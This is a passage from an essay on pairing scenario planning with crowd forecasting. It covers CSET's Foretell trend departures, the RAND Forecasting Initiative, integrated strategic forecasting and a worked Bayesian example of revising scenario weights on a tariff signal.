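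Scoblic and Tetlock reply that precise wording leaves less room for wishful reading, and that a varied set of questions, like a diversified share portfolio, keeps any one sign from counting too much. Varying the questions limits the harm from including an unimportant sign, but doesn't help if analysts leave out an important one.

Their own examples show how hard it is to choose. China's economy had not grown by 10% in a year since 2010, so even someone confident that China would dominate the world by 2050 had little reason to expect 10% growth in 2023. Official growth that year was 5.2%, and Taiwan kept the island, but we learn very little about 2050 from either answer.

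### Foretell's three versions of 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried a simplified version of the idea on a forecasting site called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry booms and falls out with the Defense Department. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms with the help of remote workers around the world. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy worsens and the industry comes to rely on defence money. They left out the fourth combination, easing tensions and a declining industry, because they judged it unlikely after talking to experts.

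They then broke each scenario into "predictors", the trends that would lead to it, and found statistics to stand in for each predictor. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, saw the past figures and forecast future ones. An algorithm also extended the past figures automatically. The gap between the two forecasts is the trend departure:

Trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

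For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of less trade. Page and colleagues averaged this with departures of 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for American opinion of China and 0 for Chinese flights into Japanese airspace, and got 0.6 for rising tensions.

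The table shows all five predictors and whether each reading counted for or against a scenario.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Defense Department investment in AI research | +0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | For | For | Against |
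| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Not used | Against | For |
| Remote work in technology | +5.2 | Not used | For | Against |
| **Plain average** | | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the main contenders. They did not calculate the averages in the last row, which instead put "Virtually Integrated" first. It ranks first only because of one predictor, the share of software jobs open to remote workers. That share had been steady before the pandemic, so its sudden rise counted as an enormous surprise. Without that predictor, "Virtually Integrated" comes last.

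They had good reason not to take this final step, which they said would magnify errors in choosing and weighting the predictors. But without it, readers had to combine the evidence using their own judgement, which the numbers were meant to constrain.

By 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, as in "Tense Economic-Security Balance". Foretell's reading had ruled out one of three scenarios, leaving this one and one other. That is a modest success, because tensions had already been rising for years by 2020, and anyone who expected the trend to continue would have ruled out the same scenario.

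### How well the crowd forecast the signs

Foretell later checked the crowd's forecasts on the first 16 statistics with known results. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* reports that, on the scale used for trend departures, the average error was 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.56 for the projections. The crowd was closer on eight statistics and the projections on three, while the other five were practically ties. For trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the algorithm projected $635 billion, compared with an actual figure of $560 billion.

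This is a better result than in the Forecasting Research Institute's long tournament, where even the median forecast did no better than extending the trend. But a crowd only as good as the algorithm would win at least eight of the 11 decided contests about 11% of the time. The algorithm's only information about the pandemic was also what had already reached its data. Some questions stayed open to forecasts during the period they covered, although CSET found that this made no material difference in the cases it checked.

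One of the crowd's mistakes was to expect Defense Department spending on AI contracts and grants to run well above the projection, when it actually came in below. Higher spending was one of the two signs that had led Page and colleagues to favour the scenarios with rising tensions. Their conclusion still held because the other sign was stronger.

In a second trial, CSET used forecasts to examine a disagreement about whether relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve over five years. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then compared the optimists' forecasts with those of the rest of the group and with more than 2,700 forecasts from nearly 400 people on Foretell. The optimists and the rest of the group differed significantly on three statistics: Americans' confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies, and the value of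 those companies' defence contracts. The Foretell crowd agreed with the less optimistic group on all three.

That gives the optimists something specific to reconsider. But with only 17 people, a few differences could easily have come from who happened to take part. The summary of the results also does not report that anyone changed their mind.

The experts also disagreed about whether a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would, and none of the others did. The crowd could not settle this disagreement, and a forecast of the sector's revenue is of little use without agreement on whether higher revenue is a good sign.

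### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

In January 2022, CSET handed Foretell over to INFER, a larger government forecasting programme that the University of Maryland's intelligence and security laboratory ran with Cultivate Labs, the company behind the forecasting software. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), Open Philanthropy provided the seed funding, and the founders hoped to expand to classified government sites. INFER aimed to help officials break down high-risk issues and to reduce their blind spots by bringing in outside views.

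RAND took over the programme in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) lists work on Russian disinformation, African security and Chinese lithography, where RAND compared the crowd with its own analysts. A group of 50 "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their track records, consistently beat the rest of the crowd that year. RAND hired six of them to teach its analysts and to learn from the analysts' subject knowledge.

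RAND has since ended the programme and shut the site. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive covers 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions over seven seasons. It also shows the forecasters' accuracy rankings and how the crowd's forecast on each question changed.

### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a fuller version of the method, called integrated strategic forecasting, which they describe as exploratory. It has five steps:

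1. **Scoping.** The organisers agree on the topic, the period, the aims and who will use the results.
2. **Scenarios and decomposition.** They develop scenarios in the usual way, break them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, and turn the signals into forecasting questions.
3. **Mapping.** They arrange the questions under their signals and drivers, and decide which matter most.
4. **Reintegration and tracking.** They feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising answer is a reason to reconsider the assumptions.
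5. **Resolution and repetition.** They brief policymakers in time for the next round of planning and start again.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* defines a driver as something that directly influences the larger issue, and a sub-driver as one element of a driver. Suppose a European carmaker wants to know whether world trade will split into rival blocs. One driver is European trade policy, and a sub-driver is protection for battery makers. A signal would be the tariff on imported batteries, and a forecasting question could be whether it will exceed 50% before the end of next year.

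The organisers keep the questions with the highest value of information, those whose answers would most change their view of the larger issue. Foretell's published steps included no such filter. The filter is probably the new method's most important addition, because forecasters have limited time and most statistics about trade or technology would look much the same in several scenarios.

### A signal and two scenarios

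The carmaker is deciding whether to build a battery factory in Europe. It has two scenarios for 2035, "rival blocs" and "open trade", and gives each a 50% weight. Its experts think the tariff has a 40% chance of coming in if the world is heading for rival blocs, and 10% if it is heading for open trade. That makes a 25% chance overall, and the forecasters agree.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight on rival blocs if the tariff comes in:

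(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80%

If the deadline passes without a tariff, the same rule gives (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.75 = 40%.

Six months later, the European Commission opens an inquiry into battery imports, and the forecasters raise their probability for the tariff from 25% to 50%. The carmaker does not yet know whether it will be imposed, so it averages the weights it would give rival blocs with and without the tariff. The weight becomes 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

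| | Rival blocs | Open trade |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Weight when the tariff forecast reaches 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Weight if the tariff comes in | 80% | 20% |
| Weight if it does not | 40% | 60% |

The chance of the tariff has doubled, but the probabilities of the scenarios have shifted by only ten points, even though the tariff is a fairly good signal of which scenario is unfolding. If the experts had put the chance of a tariff at 40% in the rival blocs scenario and 30% in the other, a doubling from 35% to 70% would have raised the probability of rival blocs from 50% to only 54%.

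The calculation also assumes that the inquiry affects the scenarios' probabilities only by making the tariff more likely. If the Commission is responding to one company's complaint about unfair prices, a tariff would be a weaker sign of a world splitting into blocs, and the 80% would be too high.

A second signal could mislead the carmaker further if it overlaps with the first. Suppose limits on mineral exports are as strong a sign of rival blocs as the tariff. Seeing both should raise the weight on that scenario from 80% to 94% if they happen for separate reasons, but should leave it at 80% if one law always brings in both. Foretell's measures of US–China tension may overlap in this way, because one dispute can reduce trade and worsen public opinion at once.

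The whole revision depends on the experts' estimates of 40% and 10%, which are the weakest numbers in the example. They are unaided judgements, and although a tournament can score the tariff forecast, it can hardly score these two estimates, because only one future happens.

### Forecasts in games and intelligence analysis

Games explore what might follow from an event, and forecasts can estimate how likely the event is. In mid-February 2022, an official who had seen both the Marine Corps game and the Metaculus forecast would have been warned that war was more likely than not and that Russia might move on Kyiv early. Neither source alone gave both warnings. But the official would still have overrated the Russian army, as both sources did.

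A 2026 RAND paper is about how adding forecasting to games can strengthen decisions, learning and strategic assessment in defence organisations, according to Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026), a discussion prompted by the paper. The idea is old. Brewer's *Gaming* (1974), also a RAND paper, discussed games as a forecasting tool and listed validation methods among the topics that still needed research.

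Some wargamers would rather not be judged on forecasts. CDR Salamander (2026), in *The Use and Abuse of War Games*, praises a *Naval War College Review* article in which Charles Edward Gehrke argues that wargames are "structurally unsuited" to the standards of a forecasting instrument. According to his title, they teach "threat recognition, not prediction". Players might learn to recognise a threat without being able to say how likely it is, which would make a separate forecast more useful. Researchers could test recognition by showing players and non-players the early news of a developing crisis and seeing who identifies it sooner.

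AI systems have begun to play against people too. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reported in October on a Marine Corps tournament between humans and AI. An AI that wins such a tournament will not necessarily help a planner foresee an opponent's moves, because real commanders make mistakes. Russian commanders' mistakes in 2022, for example, shaped the war in Ukraine.

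In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend that intelligence analysts add forecasting to the structured analytic techniques they already use. These are step-by-step methods for making an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which colleagues argue from an opponent's point of view. Stebbins and colleagues present forecasting as a supplement to these techniques that would help analysts word their questions and express uncertainty.

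Adding probability forecasts to the techniques analysts already use is probably the easiest way to get analysts to accept forecasting, but it could also keep a poor technique in use. An agency could find out which techniques help by having some analysts use a technique before forecasting and others forecast without it, then comparing the accuracy of their forecasts.

### Is the combination better than its parts?

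A proper test would give some planners scenarios, some forecasts and some both, then compare how much each group anticipated and how well it judged the chances. Foretell's trials compared a crowd with trend lines, and two groups of experts with each other and with the crowd. Neither included planners who had only one of the methods. The Good Judgment Project's scenario training comes closer because it improved people's probability estimates, but they were answering questions they had been given.

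An inexpensive experiment could test the central claim that scenarios lead to better questions. Researchers could have two teams each write ten questions on each of 20 policy issues. One team would hold a scenario workshop first, while members of the other would work alone, using the news. Three years later, people who had seen neither list would name the main developments on each issue, and the researchers would count how many each team had asked about. If the workshop team had covered no more developments than the other team, organisations could continue forecasting without holding scenario workshops.

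The hardest part of the teams' job would be asking about a break with the past. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, says that intelligence analysts do quite well when they use sound techniques to extrapolate from the present. It treats breaks from the norm and wholly new developments as separate cases. Foretell's trend departures were designed to catch breaks, but only in statistics that someone had already thought to track.

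### Developments outside the scenarios

The 11 statistics in Foretell's 2020 assessment covered areas such as trade, visas, research funding and job advertisements, but none measured what AI systems could do. ChatGPT came out two years later and set off much of the boom that made "Tense Economic-Security Balance" look right. The scenario included the boom but not its main cause, so a policymaker who followed the indicators closely could still have been surprised by the boom.

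Weights on a fixed set of scenarios can hide this kind of gap, because the carmaker's two weights always add up to 100%, whatever happens. Suppose the carmaker instead keeps 10% for "neither", and then sees an event that had only a 2% chance in each of its two scenarios, such as a cheap new battery that needs no imported minerals. If the event had a 30% chance in the futures the carmaker failed to imagine, the weight on "neither" rises from 10% to about 63% (0.03 ÷ 0.048). The 30% is a guess about futures nobody has described, so the exact result means little. But an event that was very unlikely in every scenario is a strong reason to write new ones, which is the recommended step in integrated strategic forecasting after a surprising answer.

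The carmaker would notice the battery this way only if one of its questions covered the battery or someone was reading the news. AI forecasters could help, since the best have probably matched skilled people on at least one benchmark. RAND's programme and its predecessors published 409 questions in seven seasons, and Page and colleagues thought their method needed many more statistics and forecasters to reach its potential. If AI can supply good probabilities cheaply, an organisation could track thousands of questions, including many that belong to none of its scenarios. Its planners would then have to work out which changes in probability deserved their attention, something the diplomats who wrote those two million cables often did badly.
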